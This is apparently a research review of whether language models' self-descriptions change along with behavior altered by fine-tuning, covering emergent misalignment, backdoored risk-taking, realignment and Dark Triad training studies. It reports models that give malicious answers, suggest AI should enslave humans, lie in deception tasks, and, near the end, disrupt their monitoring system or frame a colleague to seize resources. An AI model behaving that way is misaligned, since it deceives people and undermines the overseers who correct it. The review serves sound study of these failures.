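Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of self-awareness share a direction. They trained separate copies of one model on risky choices and on insecure code. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. These low values are weaker evidence for separate directions than they look, because Wang and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same task, describing a numerical function, could also point in quite different directions across training runs.

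The transfer test is more convincing. When the researchers applied the insecure-code directions to the questions about risk, only 10% to 11% of answers described the model as risk-seeking. With the risk directions, 18% to 22% of answers described the model as writing insecure code. These results are also a rough matched control, since they show that an adapter or vector of the same form, trained on different content, does not make a model call itself risk-seeking.

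Risky lottery choices and insecure code may reflect unrelated traits, but behavior can be just as task-specific within risk-taking. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, derived steering directions from models' decisions in one of two gambling tasks, turning over cards or inflating a balloon. The directions kept only 7% of their effect on the other task.

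This is a problem for any test that reports one score for a general trait. Suppose a recklessness questionnaire has 20 items, four each on money, code, driving, health and friendship. Training a model on lotteries raises the four money items by 3 points on a seven-point scale and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average rises by only 0.6. A researcher who compared that average with the model's lottery choices would conclude that the questionnaire barely changes with behavior, even though the relevant items changed a lot. A researcher who scored only the money items would see the score and the lottery choices change together, and might wrongly attribute this to general recklessness.

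To support a general score, researchers need to train the behavior in one domain and show that both item responses and behavior change in others. Contreras found high internal consistency across 25 models, but this can't replace that test because the consistency may not hold within one model as training changes it.

### Training on trait-typical dialogue

Another approach is to train on behavior from many situations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built a set of 100,000 short dialogues that express high or low levels of the Big Five traits. They trained text generators on about 846,000 Facebook posts, each paired with its author's personality scores, and used them to generate contrasting replies to 10,000 everyday social situations. In one example, a speaker says that lying in bed makes them tired. The high-openness reply is a suggestion to get snacks to make it more fun,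 and the low-openness reply is a request to stick to the plan.

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3 models on these dialogues, using either the replies alone or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The models then took two personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. On the Big Five Inventory, the larger model fine-tuned on the replies alone averaged 5.0 out of 5 for high trait levels and 1.3 for low ones.

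These scores changed a lot, but training may have contributed little. The test prompts, like the training prompts, named the trait and the level that the model was supposed to show. Instructing the model to show the trait, without training, produced averages of 5.0 and 1.6. Only the difference between the trained and prompted scores can count as an effect of training, and here it is 0.3 points at the low end. The two questionnaires also gave different results for the smaller model. After DPO, its neuroticism scores for the high and low levels were 3.5 and 1.1 on the inventory, but 3.8 and 3.7 on the IPIP-NEO.

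The other main outcomes were reasoning benchmarks, on which the larger model averaged 60.9 after ordinary fine-tuning for high conscientiousness and 56.9 for low, compared with 54.5 for the original model without a personality prompt. Li and colleagues note that conscientious people tend to do better on reasoning tasks. But a mathematics score does not measure whether a model acts conscientiously, for example by checking its work or finishing a tedious job. The team also analyzed the language of the trained models' replies to new social situations. This is closer to measuring behavior, though it concerns style of expression more than conduct. BIG5-CHAT therefore shows that a trained and instructed model can answer a questionnaire in character. To test whether questionnaire answers and behavior change together, researchers would have to remove the trait label from the prompt and have independent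 readers rate the model's ordinary replies.

### When behavior changes and the report does not

One of the original risk results failed to replicate. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, which is called a backdoor, and tested whether the models could report having one. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on the same task. It learned the conditional behavior almost perfectly, including on new examples, but was worse than the original model at reporting the backdoor. A model's self-report can therefore reflect a simple tendency but miss a conditional one. This matters because many human traits are partly conditional, such as a temper that appears only under provocation.

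The form of the question also matters. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on behaviors such as always choosing the cheapest home, then asked them open questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models of 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters described the trained behavior less than 10% of the time. Unlike some other models in the study, these had not been trained to conceal what they had learned.

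The researchers then trained one small adapter to make many such models describe their behavior and applied it to models it had not been trained on. The rate of correct descriptions rose to 37.7% for the smallest model size and 77.3% for the largest. Adding just one vector more than doubled the rate in the 14-billion-parameter model, so Shenoy and colleagues think the models already held the information and needed only a small change to express it. The adapter also produces false reports, often attributing to a model a behavior from the adapter's own training set. Questionnaire items name the trait, which makes them easier for a model to answer than an open question, so a questionnaire may still detect a change that models rarely volunteer. A model's failure to mention a behavior is poor evidence that the behavior is absent.

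The steering results of Kocielnik and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the original finding. Steering with directions derived from models' own decisions changed risk-taking in all 16 combinations of method, model and task. The median change was 42 times the standard deviation produced by random directions for risk-taking, but only 1.8 times for self-reports, which is within the range the researchers attributed to chance. Model size doesn't explain the contrast, since these models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and a model with 9 billion got a perfect score on the risk questions in Bozoukov and colleagues' study. The directions may have captured a narrow behavior, such as turning over more cards, which would fit their failure to transfer between tasks. If so, the nearly unchanged self-reports are not evidence against the questionnaires.

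### Whose tendency the model describes

A model that calls itself risk-seeking may be reporting its own tendency, or it may have learned what kind of agent makes the choices in its training data and be describing that agent. Plunkett's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because the model answers in the role of Macbeth rather than as itself.

The experiment excludes some simpler explanations. The model made its choices and reported its weights in separate conversations, so it could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the model introspects or the training merely produced accurate reports as a side effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* goes further and holds that the risk result requires privileged access to the model's own internals. That seems too strong, because anyone who studied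 the training examples would also call the agent in them risk-seeking, and the model could have formed the same description during training.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models without special fine-tuning barely predict their own behavior. As a control, they compared each question about the model with the same question about "capable AI agents in general". A researcher could add a similar control to the risk experiment by asking the fine-tuned model how much risk it takes, how much other AI systems take and how much a typical person takes. If all three answers rise equally, the training has changed how the model answers any question about risk, whereas a rise in only the first means the answer is about the model in particular. This control is especially important given Wang's account, because a constant push toward the concept of risk could affect all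 three answers. The example questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about the model itself, so their scores cannot separate these possibilities.

A model's self-report can be valid without introspection, as long as it depends on the disposition. If it depends only on what the training examples depicted, it will go out of date when something else changes the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict the recorded rates, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described earlier versions of themselves. The remedy is to change the behavior a second time and ask again. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, using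 models they first made broadly harmful and then retrained.

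## Self-assessment after training on narrow misbehavior

Vaugrante and colleagues could make their models broadly harmful with a small dataset because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of misbehavior makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. This has an advantage over lottery training for testing a self-report, because the behavior changes far outside the training examples and a score for general harmfulness should therefore change too.

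### From insecure code to broad harm

Betley, Tan and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, they removed all comments from the code and searched it for security-related keywords, so the examples contain insecure code but no text that labels it as insecure.

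They then asked questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a press summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that the fine-tuned model gave bad answers to such questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The rates depend heavily on the questions. A referee for *Nature* noted that on 48 preregistered questions, every model except GPT-4o misbehaved about 3% of the time or less, and the researchers responded with higher figures for GPT-4.1.

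In a matched control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but users asked for it for legitimate reasons, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. One referee took this to mean that training reinforces whatever motive would explain the answers. Another thought the harmless requests might act as a strong contextual cue. On either interpretation, exposure to flawed code is not enough to cause broad misalignment.

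The researchers also compared their models with "jailbroken" ones, which had learned to comply with harmful requests. Unlike the researchers' models, the jailbroken ones did not volunteer malicious answers to innocent questions.

Emergent misalignment also occurs after training on data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers did not.

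### Misaligned, then realigned

Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, one on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and the other on the 6,000 insecure-code examples. They then retrained the trivia copies on the same questions with correct answers, and the code copies on the same tasks with secure code. At each stage they took three measurements, all scaled from 0 to 1.

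For harmfulness, the researchers gave the model 320 prompts meant to provoke stereotypes, insults or dangerous advice, collected ten answers to each, and kept the one that a judge model scored as most harmful. For intentions, the model chose between two actions in a short hypothetical situation, such as whether to tell the truth when doing so conflicts with its own objectives. For self-assessment, the model described itself as harmless or harmful in four formats. It chose one of the two words, gave a number from 0 to 10, and rated its agreement with statements about itself. In the fourth format, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in one language and harmful agents in another, and the researchers recorded which language the model used.

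The table gives each score before training, after the harmful training and after retraining. The intentions and self-assessment columns cover only the contrast between harmless and harmful.

| Model and training data | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | .07 → .80 → .18 | .00 → 1.00 → .00 | .00 → .64 → .00 |
| Mini, trivia | .08 → .60 → .52 | .00 → .95 → .23 | .00 → .59 → .26 |
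| Nano, trivia | .07 → .73 → .60 | .00 → .82 → .03 | .06 → .63 → .17 |
| Full, code | .07 → .41 → .17 | .00 → .10 → .01 | .00 → .59 → .08 |
| Mini, code | .08 → .56 → .32 | .00 → .27 → .05 | .00 → .24 → .31 |
| Nano, code | .07 → .21 → .23 | .00 → .19 → .08 | .06 → .27 → .31 |

The harmful training raised all three scores in all six cases. Across the 15 model versions, including the three originals, harmfulness scores had a rank correlation of .79 with self-assessment scores and .90 with intentions scores. Subtracting each original model's scores from those of its retrained versions gives twelve pairs of changes. Changes in harmfulness correlate .67 with changes in self-assessment and .77 with changes in intentions. These last two correlations are close to a standardized form of the intervention covariance defined earlier, but the twelve pairs are not independent because each realigned model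 was trained from a misaligned one.

### Why reversal is stronger evidence than a single shift

The original models score almost 0 on self-assessed harmfulness, so nearly any disturbance will raise the score. A model that answered at random would average about .5, and in two of the four formats, the researchers also scored ambiguous answers as exactly .5. A model whose answers only became more erratic after fine-tuning would therefore appear to recognize that it had become harmful.

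Realigning a model tests whether fine-tuning itself causes the damage, because it adds a second round of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning were the cause, the self-assessment score should have stayed high or risen further. Instead, the average over all models and six contrasts (such as good or evil, honest or dishonest) fell from .53 to .19. The full-size trivia model's harmfulness and self-assessment scores both rose after the first round and fell after the second, so its self-description changed with its behavior both times.

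If a model's self-description recovers when its training is reversed, the training may still have changed the self-description directly, rather than through the model's conduct. A model trained to get trivia wrong may have learned to answer questions wrongly in general. If the original model would call itself good, this one would call itself evil, however it behaved. Training on correct trivia would remove this habit and restore the old self-description. The results partly support this explanation, because trivia models described themselves as most harmful when choosing between two words and least harmful when giving a number. But a habit of wrong answers does not obviously explain a switch of language. Realigning a trivia model with secure code would be a cleaner test. This should be possible, because Betley's team mention in the *Peer Review File* that harmless examples from a different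 field can also reduce emergent misalignment.

The reversal was also incomplete, and harmfulness and self-assessment did not always recover together. After retraining, the nano trivia model still scored .60 for harmfulness, but its intentions score had fallen to .03 and its self-assessment to .17. Anyone relying on its answers about itself would have thought the retraining had worked. In the mini code model, by contrast, harmfulness fell from .56 to .32 while self-assessed harmfulness rose slightly, from .24 to .31. Self-assessed harmfulness also fell in four of the five models whose harmfulness fell reliably on retraining.

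### Trivia and code compared

Trivia training had larger effects than code training on every measure. Averaged over the three model sizes, harmfulness reached .71 after trivia and .39 after code, and self-assessed harmfulness reached .62 and .36. The gap was much wider for intentions, which reached .92 after trivia and .19 after code.

Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the code models were less misaligned. They also report that these models often gave random or inappropriate output, such as programming instructions in reply to an ordinary question. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw the same tendency in their code-trained models, and their grader does not count code as misaligned. Code replies therefore lower the harmfulness score without showing that the model behaves any better. In the terms used earlier, code training reduces the valid rate.

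Weaker misalignment can't be the whole explanation, however. The two mini models were about equally harmful, at .60 after trivia and .56 after code, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they described themselves very differently depending on what they had learned to do wrong. The trivia model chose the harmful intention 95% of the time and the code model 27%, and their self-assessments were .59 and .24.

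The team also gave the models the 36-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which was written for people and has respondents rate how well statements about matters such as care, loyalty and authority describe them. They scored it from −.5, for the original model's usual moral orientation, to .5, for the opposite one. Trivia training moved the average from −.17 to .09, and retraining moved it back to −.30. Code training moved it from −.17 to −.29, further toward the original orientation, although the models had become more harmful. The score therefore followed behavior after one kind of harmful training but moved in the opposite direction after the other. Vaugrante and colleagues attributed some of this inconsistency to ambiguous items.

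Many prompts in the harmfulness measure ask for harmful content, such as instructions for forging a diploma. A jailbroken model would score high on these prompts but could reasonably call itself helpful, and Betley's team regard such a model as quite different from a misaligned one. The study has no jailbroken comparison model, so we don't know how much of the rise in harmfulness came from lost refusals and how much from misalignment.

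### Six domains and two patterns

The difference between trivia and code suggested that self-assessment might depend on the kind of harmful training. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. Weckauff was also a lead researcher on the realignment study. The team fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an openly available model, on six training sets: risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, bad medical advice, insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice.

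They measured harmfulness with 350 questions and a judge model, counting an answer as harmful if it scored above 3 on a five-point scale. As in the earlier study, they also generated ten answers per question and kept the worst. They measured self-assessment in the same four formats, this time contrasting "aligned" with "misaligned".

In a new task, the researchers described two AI systems to the model and asked which one it more closely resembled in its "values, tendencies, and typical behaviour". One system is cautious and challenges stereotypes, while the other might say that gender equality is unnecessary. The researchers based the descriptions on answers from the harmfulness test, varied which description came first, and ran each of the 150 items ten times.

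In a second new task, the researchers showed the model its own earlier answer to one of the 350 questions beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. One of the two answers was always harmful and the other harmless. The researchers repeated both tasks on Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | Worst of ten harmful (Qwen) | Picks misaligned system (Qwen) | Picks misaligned system (Llama) | Claims own highly harmful answers (Qwen) | Claims own highly harmful answers (Llama) |
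|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% | 14% | 25% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% | below 50% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% | below 50% | 41% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the financial, sports and medical models "coherent-persona" models because they behave harmfully and identify with the misaligned system. The code, security and legal models also behave harmfully but identify with the aligned system, so the researchers call them "inverted-persona" models. The pattern is weaker in Llama, but the training sets divide in the same way.

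### Counting the agreement

All six kinds of training made Qwen more harmful. On the question about two systems, three of the six models picked the misaligned description more often. The other three never picked it, so their rate did not increase. Sign agreement is therefore three out of six.

The original model's self-assessment score was .04. The code, security and legal models scored between .28 and .41, and the other three also scored higher than the original. Sign agreement is six out of six, which differs from the previous count even though the models, training and behavior measure are the same.

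These results are less contradictory than they seem. A choice between two descriptions shows only which side of the midpoint a model is on, whereas the self-assessment score also shows how far it has moved. A model whose score rose from .04 to .41 has moved a long way but is still closer to the aligned end. Taking the majority answer over ten runs makes the choice question even less sensitive. Weckauff and colleagues accept that self-report partly shifted in these three models.

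But the count of six is also weaker evidence than it looks. The inverted-persona models scored between the floor and .5. Erratic answers alone could produce scores in that range, and there was no realignment step to rule this out. The score is also an average over four formats, so a value of .35 could mean that all four rose moderately, or that one rose sharply and the others barely moved.

Sign agreement does not account for the sizes of the changes. The three models that picked the misaligned system had worst-of-ten rates of 87 to 93%, and the three that did not had rates of 65, 97 and 92%. Across all six, the covariance between picking the misaligned system and harmfulness is slightly positive, but only because of the insecure-code model, which had the 65% rate. Without it the covariance is negative, because the security and legal models were on average more harmful than the models that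 picked the misaligned system. If a researcher had tested only the financial, sports and medical models, the question about two systems would have looked like an excellent measure of misalignment.

Keeping only the worst of ten answers makes a model's usual behaviour look worse than it is. If each answer has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. With $p=.10$ this is .65, the figure for the insecure-code model. Questions differ in how likely they are to draw a harmful answer, so the true average for a single answer would be higher than 10%, but it could still be well below half. Such a model's report that its "typical behaviour" resembles the aligned system might be accurate. The scoring method doesn't explain the split between the two groups, because the security and legal models were at least as harmful on this measure as the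 models that picked the misaligned system.

### Recognizing harmful answers

Weckauff and colleagues use the task with the model's own answers to support the split. They acknowledge that a model choosing between two descriptions might respond to surface features of the text, but argue that this is less likely because the second task gives the same grouping.

The models' choices in that task, however, have little to do with recognizing their own writing. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was highly harmful. In both cases it was mostly choosing the harmless text, whoever had written it. The financial model chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was highly harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. A model could produce either pattern by always leaning toward the better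 or the worse of two texts. The task therefore repeats the question about two systems, with concrete answers instead of descriptions. It shows that the preference is stable across materials, but not that the model knows what it tends to write.

In a third task, each model predicted how harmful a judge would find its answer, either before writing it or after seeing it. On this task, models that identified with the misaligned system did no better than models that did not. All six models guessed too high for their harmless answers and too low for their harmful ones, and they made similar errors when they rated other models' answers. Weckauff and colleagues note that this could be ordinary regression to the mean, in which uncertain guesses cluster near the middle of the scale.

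### What separates the training sets

Nobody knows which property of the training data determines whether a model describes itself as misaligned. Subject matter doesn't explain it well, because the model trained on bad legal advice behaved like the one trained on insecure code, even though bad legal advice seems closer to bad medical or financial advice.

The origin of the data fits the split better. The financial, sports and medical sets come from Turner and colleagues, the legal and security sets from Chua and colleagues, and the code set from Betley's team. The split could therefore reflect differences in how each group generated its examples, such as how blatant the bad advice is or how it is phrased. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their advice data caused more misalignment than their code data. Chua's group also produced a set of harmful medical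 advice, which would allow a simple test. If a model trained on that set identified with the aligned system, the subject of the advice would not be the cause.

The fine-tuning method may matter too. Weckauff and colleagues used low-rank adapters throughout, with a single random seed. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the breadth of emergent misalignment in this family of Qwen models depends on whether they are trained with low-rank adapters or full fine-tuning.

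### Self-assessment that rises without more harm

In another experiment, Weckauff and colleagues changed the self-report using data unrelated to harm. They used 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They added this training before or after training on financial, medical or sports advice, and compared the result with training on the advice alone.

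When the consciousness examples came first, the finished models described themselves as more misaligned, but their harmful answers hardly increased. This matches the case in the earlier four-outcome table where only the score changes. Consciousness training seems to have created or strengthened a direct path to the self-report. In the linear model, $d$ is close to zero for the added training, and $s$ accounts for almost all of the change in score.

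This interpretation assumes that the behavior measure could have risen. Judged by the worst of ten answers to each question, the three models were already harmful on 87 to 93% of questions, so the measure had little room to rise. A set of milder questions would give a clearer result.

When the consciousness examples came after the advice, both harmfulness and self-assessed misalignment fell, an apparent case of joint movement. But a control set of 600 examples, in which the assistant denies being conscious, reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so claims of consciousness were evidently not necessary for the reduction. Further training was not enough by itself, because a third set, in which the assistant claims to be self-aware, did not have the same effect. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that both the examples claiming consciousness and those denying it may have reinforced the model's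 standard role as an AI assistant.

The order of training determined whether the self-report changed along with behavior or without a change in behavior. The same 600 examples raised self-assessed misalignment when they came first and lowered it when they came last. A self-assessment score would therefore be hard to interpret if the model's training history were unknown, even if its behavior were well documented.

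### Internal directions for harm and self-assessment

The team also looked for a reason inside the models. At every eighth layer, they averaged the activations for a model's harmful answers and for its harmless answers, then took the difference:

$$\mathbf d_{\text{harm}}=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}.$$

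Here $\bar{\mathbf h}$ is an average activation vector, and dividing by the length leaves only the direction. A second direction, $\mathbf d_{\text{self}}$, comes from the same calculation applied to answers in which the model assessed itself as misaligned or aligned. In all six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was close to zero, so they were nearly perpendicular.

The directions did carry information. A simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless answers with an area under the curve (AUC) of .75 to .95, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For self-assessment, the AUC was above .9 from the eighth layer on. Classifiers trained on one model also worked on the others. But a classifier trained on harmful behavior did not reliably predict self-assessment, or vice versa.

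Weckauff and colleagues conclude that a model encodes harmful behavior and self-assessment independently, which would allow one to change without the other. That may be right, but it does not explain why behavior and self-description changed together in the financial model but not in the legal model, because the directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment were equally close to perpendicular in both.

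Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence of separate causes. Activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The two directions here also come from very different texts: full answers to provocative questions for one, and mostly single words and numbers for the other. An earlier change in the model could still drive both. In the risk experiment, adding one vector changed both a model's lottery choices and its description of itself. A similar experiment could add or remove the harm direction while the model answers the self-assessment questions. If self-assessment stayed the same, the case for independence would be much stronger.

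Comparing directions across models only partly supports the division into two groups. The harm directions of the financial, sports and medical models were similar to one another (cosines of .65 to .81), as were those of the legal and security models (.81). But the medical model's harm direction was also similar to those of the legal and security models (.70 to .72). The self-assessment directions varied more across models, with a cosine of .89 between the legal and security models and .13 between the financial and code models.

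### Scenario answers

Neither study gave its misaligned models a scenario-based trait test like STAR or TRAIT, and no one else seems to have done so. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) studies a related subject, but it uses narrow fine-tuning to try to induce narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism directly, instead of checking whether such traits appear after training on something else.

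The intentions questions in the realignment study are the nearest substitute. They describe a situation and ask the model to choose between two actions, so it does not have to describe itself. In the full-size GPT-4.1, code and trivia training raised self-assessed harmfulness by almost the same amount, to .59 and .64. Code training raised the rate of choosing the harmful action only slightly, to 10%, while trivia training raised it to 100%. Measured harmfulness was .41 after code training and .80 after trivia training. The scenario answers showed more clearly than self-assessment that the trivia model was more harmful, but they showed little of the code model's harmfulness.

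Many of the options in these questions are labeled as moral or immoral, unlike those in a proper scenario test. One item asks the model to steer a situation in a "morally positive" or a "morally negative" direction, and another offers a choice between reducing harm and accepting it. A model can answer from the labels without judging the situation. STAR's dilemmas don't mark either piece of advice as the bad one. A misaligned model's answers to such dilemmas would show whether harmful training also changes traits like empathy and impulsiveness when the wrong answer isn't labeled.

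## Training on test answers and measuring what else changes

In the studies of emergent misalignment, researchers trained models to misbehave and then asked the models about themselves. Other researchers have done the reverse, training a model to give certain answers about itself and then looking for changes elsewhere.

When training a model on test answers also changes its other behavior, the change is stronger evidence that the test measures the trait if that behavior is less like the training. A model may answer a second questionnaire about the same trait differently just because its statements resemble those in the first. Choices in described dilemmas are less like the training because a dilemma need not mention the trait, and ordinary replies to users and actions with tools are even less like it.

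### Fine-tuning on Dark Triad questionnaires

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in people. Four were from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Meta.

The training sets were small, with 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. For the OpenAI models, the researchers dropped 20 psychopathy statements that violated the company's usage policies. Each example asked how the model would respond to a statement, and the answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever gave the higher trait score. The researchers reworded some statements so that half the answers in each set were "strongly agree", which kept the models from just learning to agree. They also combined the three sets into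 a "dark" set of about 140 statements, and made "light" versions of all four sets by reversing every answer.

Each model then took the Short Dark Triad five times. This 27-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, shares no items with the training sets.

| Training set | Machiavellianism score | Narcissism score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
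| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three (dark) | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

The light models averaged 1.89 over the whole questionnaire, below the original models on every subscale. A side effect of the answer format would push the scores of dark and light models the same way, so the content of the answers must have mattered. Lulla and colleagues take the new items as evidence that the models generalized instead of memorizing. The items support this only in part, because psychologists wrote all of these questionnaires to measure the same three traits, so the new statements resemble the old ones in meaning.

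The models also took an empathy questionnaire, which is a self-report like the Short Dark Triad. The dark models scored lower on sharing other people's feelings. The largest drop, from 4.64 to 2.39 after Machiavellian training, was on a subscale where low scores indicate pleasure at others' suffering.

### Dilemmas and lies

The team then gave the models 20 moral dilemmas and asked whether to take a harmful action. In ten, called congruent, both deontology (which judges acts by rules) and utilitarianism (which judges acts by their consequences) reject the harm. In the other ten, called incongruent, the harm serves a greater good, so the two theories disagree.

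The models also played the sender in a deception task, in which the sender knows something about the payoffs that the receiver does not. In three trials, lying would benefit the sender and harm the receiver. In three others, honesty would help the receiver with little or no loss to the sender.

| Training set | Endorses harm, congruent | Endorses harm, incongruent | Deceptive lies (of 3) | Prosocial honesty (of 3) |
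|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three (dark) | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |

The dark models were about twice as likely as the originals to endorse harm that no moral theory favored. They also lied more, but by less than half a lie in three trials. Their prosocial honesty hardly changed, except that the narcissism set reduced it substantially.

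Random answers could explain some of this. A model that chose at random would endorse harm 50% of the time and score 1.5 on both deception measures, and three of the four columns move toward those values. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had overfitted to short answers and followed instructions poorly. But endorsement in the incongruent dilemmas rose from 49.6% to 71.9%, which random answering can't produce. Random answering would also have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of dilemma, but the gap was 27.3 percentage points for the original models and 27.6 for the dark ones. The dark models therefore distinguished justified from unjustified harm as well as the original models did, and endorsed more of both. After Machiavellian training, however, the gap narrowed to 17.2 points, so random answering may explain part of that model's high rate on congruent dilemmas.

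Some training items closely resemble the tests. The Machiavellian set trains models to disagree strongly with "There is no excuse for lying to someone else", which is nearly the answer to the deception task. But if models were only applying such statements, this set should have produced the most lies. It produced slightly fewer than the narcissism set, which has much less content about lying.

The study's system prompt is a bigger worry. In it, the researchers described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and told it to "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits", based on its earlier answers to psychological instruments. They added the prompt to keep the models from sticking to the training format. If the models also received it during testing, they were being instructed to carry the trained answers over to new tasks. The same instruction would have meant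 little for an original model, which had no trained answers to draw on.

The experiment also had no neutral training set, such as one about tastes in food, to show how training on 36 strongly worded answers affects a model regardless of their topic. The significance tests overstate significance because they treat repeated runs as separate observations, although all the fine-tuned models derive from seven original models.

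Lulla and colleagues call the dilemmas and the deception task behavioral measures. In this report's terms they are scenario tests, because the models only answered yes or no to whether they would take the action, and no real receiver lost anything. The team left out its interactive tasks, including a gambling game and a contest for control of resources, because a single question and answer can't reproduce them. The study therefore shows that training on self-reports changes other self-reports and scenario answers. It didn't record conduct, so it can't show whether the training changes that too.

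### Whether each trait moved separately

The questionnaire scores give little support for the paper's further claim that the models reproduced patterns specific to each trait in its sample of 318 people. Every dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on. Every dark model's largest increase over the original model was in psychopathy, and training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy more than training on psychopathy did.

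A fairer check adjusts for some training sets being stronger and some subscales scoring higher than others. After this adjustment, the three single-trait models showed an extra gain on the trained trait of 0.05 points for Machiavellianism, 0.22 for narcissism and 0.04 for psychopathy, compared with an average rise of 1.21 points across all traits. Nearly all of the change was therefore common to the three traits, with at most a small specific effect for narcissism.

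The match with people is uneven too. Models trained on the narcissism set told the most lies, and lying was among the predictors of narcissism in the human sample. But the statistical model behind that finding had a cross-validated $R^2$ of −.09, so it predicted new people's narcissism worse than guessing the average would. Endorsing harm in congruent dilemmas was linked more closely to narcissism than to Machiavellianism in people, yet the narcissism set raised it least in the language models.

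Some overlap is expected because the three traits are correlated in people, but it still limits the study's evidence for validity. If a single change makes a model agree with every unpleasant statement about itself and choose every unpleasant option, an accompanying change in its psychopathy score does not show that the score measures psychopathy.

### Self-reports that spread misalignment

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, used a model's own answers as training data instead of a psychologist's answer key. They first made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on answers that express unpopular aesthetic tastes. They then asked it questions from a dataset about AI consciousness and identity, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on its answers. As a control, they fine-tuned another fresh copy on the original GPT-4.1's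 self-reports.

They measured misalignment in four ways. The first two were the model's error rate on TruthfulQA and its answers to eight open questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. The other two tested how the model acts as an agent. In one it can disrupt the system that monitors it, and in the other it can frame a colleague to gain control over company resources.

The unweighted average of the four rates was 0.03 for the original model and 0.49 for the misaligned one. The copy trained on misaligned self-reports scored slightly higher than the misaligned model, while the control copy showed no similar effect. The copy trained on misaligned self-reports exceeded the misaligned model only on the agentic tests and was less misaligned on the verbal measures. If it had only picked up some alarming phrases, the pattern should have been the reverse. However, the model had no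 tools in the agentic tests, so they also record what it says it would do in a described situation.

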